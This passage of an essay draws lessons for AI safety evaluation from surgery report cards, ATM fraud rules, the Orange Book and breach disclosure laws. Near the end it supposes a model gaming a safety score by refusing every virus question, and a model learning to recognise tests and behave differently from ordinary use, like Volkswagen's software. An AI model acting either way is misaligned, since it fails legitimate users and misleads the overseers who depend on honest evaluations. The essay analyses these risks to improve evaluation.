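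After the report cards, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier people. Bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough sign of how ill they were, fell by 4% to 5% relative to the other states. Heart attack patients in general had not become healthier. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had made them accept only healthier candidates.

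The number of operations rose, but only among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Patients who had been in hospital were about half a percentage point more likely to have another heart attack (the average rate was 5.5%) and more than two points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure (the average rate was 9.4%). Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 3% to 4%, though the increase was not significant in the comparison with nearby states.

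Among bypass patients, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, so someone who looked only at them would have reached the opposite conclusion. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the patients being healthier, whereas earlier studies of New York had taken it as evidence of better care.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that the sickest heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years, and the balance of benefits and harms could have changed later as surgeons improved their skills or left the field. Dranove and colleagues do not oppose report cards in general, but suggest that they cover everyone with an illness, not only the patients a surgeon agrees to treat.

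An AI developer could improve a safety score in a similar way. If a test counts only harmful answers about biology, a model can do well by refusing every question about viruses. Doctors and vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and the score would not show it. The equivalent of following all heart attack patients would be to count both how often the model helps someone dangerous and how often it fails people with legitimate questions.

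### Cash machines on two sides of the Atlantic

If an American disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to refund the money or prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) reports that American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. European banks had become careless, until waves of fraud made them more careful.

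Anderson and Moore describe this as moral hazard in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they did not try very hard to prevent the problems customers complained about. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that the low American spending puzzled him for years, until the economist Hal Varian suggested this explanation.

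The banks claimed that their systems were secure, but admitted to an error in one of every 34,000 transactions, or about 30,000 errors a year at a billion transactions. When a taxi driver in Great Yarmouth was tried for stealing from a colleague after an unexplained withdrawal, the bank insisted that its system was secure. The defence asked for the evidence, the bank backed down, and the case collapsed. The banks could have found out more about their own failures, but they had little to gain from doing so.

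This comparison supports the incentive explanation, because similar technology produced different results under different rules. It is less rigorous than the studies of restaurants and hospitals. It covers only a few countries, and neither paper reports how much the banks spent or how much they lost to fraud. Other differences between the countries' banks could also have affected the results.

The comparison between British and American banks also shows why a large safety budget can be misleading. British banks had worse incentives but spent more on security, perhaps because they bought the wrong protection or had more fraud to clean up. American banks had a reason to check that their spending worked. If courts made AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause, some might become safer and even spend less on safety, by dropping measures that only look good.

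Computer owners showed the same indifference to harm suffered by others. Around 2000, criminals took over large numbers of home computers and used them to flood companies' websites with traffic. Anderson, drawing on Varian, suggests that people who would happily pay $100 to protect their own computers would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop them from being used to attack Amazon. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

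Anderson and Moore blame security problems partly on incentives, but they also argue that people cannot manage security risks better until they can measure them better. They note that software sellers often don't know how secure their own products are.

Even a well-funded, motivated defender can fail. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but its assumptions imply these lower figures.) More testing helps little. Anderson's suggestions include a new programming tool that removes a whole class of bugs and a design in which only a small part of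 the program has to be secure. The search for jailbreaks has the same weakness, because an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In 1983 the US Department of Defense tried to solve the measurement problem for computer security by publishing criteria known as the Orange Book, which government evaluators used to rate commercial products. The lowest class, D, was for products that failed to meet the requirements of any higher class. C2 required users to log in individually and the system to record what they did. The top class, A1, also required mathematical proof that the design met its security rules.

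The government then tried to create demand. A 1987 policy, known as "C2 by '92", required federal agencies to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. But enforcement was weak, and many agencies kept buying unrated systems. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation spent years building a system for class A1, then cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on sale, partly because it expected too few customers.

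Outside government, many people did not know what the ratings meant. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that familiarity with the Orange Book was uneven among computer makers, managers, auditors, insurers and users. The blog post *Musings on a Book of Orange* argues that the criteria improved some commercial products, but that "people don't pay for invisible assurance".

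A rating existed and few buyers insisted on it, which fits the incentive explanation. But the rating also did not suit most buyers' needs. Its higher classes concentrated on keeping military secrets from users without the right clearance, which a bank or a hospital did not need. Evaluation was also slow and expensive for sellers, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Microsoft was already selling the next version of Windows NT when version 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, and the rating covered only computers that were not connected to a network.

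Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. A later international scheme, the Common Criteria, has the seller pay a commercial laboratory instead, which gives the seller a reason to look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed evaluations are probably worse than average, but sellers have the same incentive in all of them. Transluce, one of the outside assessors now working at OpenAI, has avoided this problem by taking no payment from the company.

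### Laws that made companies admit to breaches

In 2003, California became the first state to require companies that lost customers' personal data to tell the people affected, and most other states followed within a few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated the laws' effect by comparing identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states that had passed a law with those in states that had not yet passed one.

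The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no significant effect, so the result depends on a fairly small change in a noisy series. The result also does not show that companies spent more on security. People who learned of a breach could freeze their credit or watch their accounts, which would reduce identity theft even if companies changed nothing.

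Breach-reporting laws still help separate the two explanations, because a company that has to report a breach already knows about it. The laws mostly gave information to customers and journalists, who could then punish the company. If companies did improve their security in response, it was probably because breaches had become more expensive. However, such a law can also discourage a company from looking for breaches, since it doesn't have to report those it never finds. An AI developer that must report dangerous incidents would have the same reason not to look for them, unless the law also required it to monitor its models.

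Publicity can also make companies repair faults faster. Anderson and Moore cite research by Ashish Arora and colleagues that found software companies fixed publicly disclosed flaws sooner. Attacks increased because criminals could read about the flaws too, but the number of reported flaws fell over time.

### When measurement raised investment

Measurement seems to have improved safety when companies could not easily get better results without making the product safer, and when someone who saw the results could reward or punish the company and would have suffered some of the harm.

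| Measure | Hard to game? | Who saw it | Was the harm theirs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash tests for drivers | Mostly | Car buyers | Yes | Redesigned cars and fewer deaths in similar crashes |
| Crash tests for pedestrians | Mostly | Car buyers | Rarely | Slower progress |
| Restaurant grades | Partly | Diners | Yes | Higher scores, unproven health benefit |
| Bypass death rates | No | Patients and their doctors | Yes | Healthier patients chosen, worse outcomes for the sickest |
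| Orange Book ratings | Mostly | Government buyers | Partly | Some better products, little demand for the highest class |
| Breach notices | Partly | Customers | Yes | Slightly less identity theft |

A few of these cases come close to isolating one condition. Los Angeles inspectors scored kitchens before and after 1998, but the scores affected revenue only when they appeared in the window, which shows the importance of visibility. Ratings for drivers and pedestrians came from the same laboratory and reached the same buyers, but differed mainly in whose safety they measured. Bypass patients had as much at stake as car buyers, but surgeons could choose their patients, while carmakers cannot choose the speed of the crash test.

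The conditions are only an interpretation of a few well-studied cases. They also leave out the law, which can replace the second and third conditions. A regulator can punish a company for harm that the regulator does not suffer, as happened with Volkswagen. But a company has a stronger reason to cheat when its customers gain nothing from an honest result, so the regulator needs a better test than a buyer would.

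### Where AI differs

Researchers could check crash ratings against real deaths because tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. A few hundred hospital admissions a year were not enough to check restaurant grades properly. AI catastrophes would be rarer and more clustered than salmonella cases, so a rating for catastrophic risk could be useless for years without anyone noticing, and governments might copy it as eagerly as they copied restaurant grades. Researchers could check ratings for common failures, such as coding agents deleting the wrong files, much sooner if developers shared their incident reports.

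Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, like pedestrians hit by a car, so pedestrian safety is a better guide than driver safety to what ratings alone would achieve.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without its developer intending it. Road tests exposed Volkswagen, and a similar check for AI would compare a model's behaviour in ordinary use with its behaviour in the laboratory. This works only if the misbehaviour is frequent enough to show up in a sample and the model does not detect that its ordinary use is being monitored.

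AI products also change faster than cars. A car's basic structure usually stays the same for several years, so its crash rating remains useful to buyers for most of that time. An AI model may have a successor within months. This matters less for automated tests, which developers can rerun on every new version and which, unlike crash tests, don't destroy the product. It matters more for slow, careful assessments. For example, Apollo Research's four-month study at OpenAI could end with a report on models that the company has already replaced.
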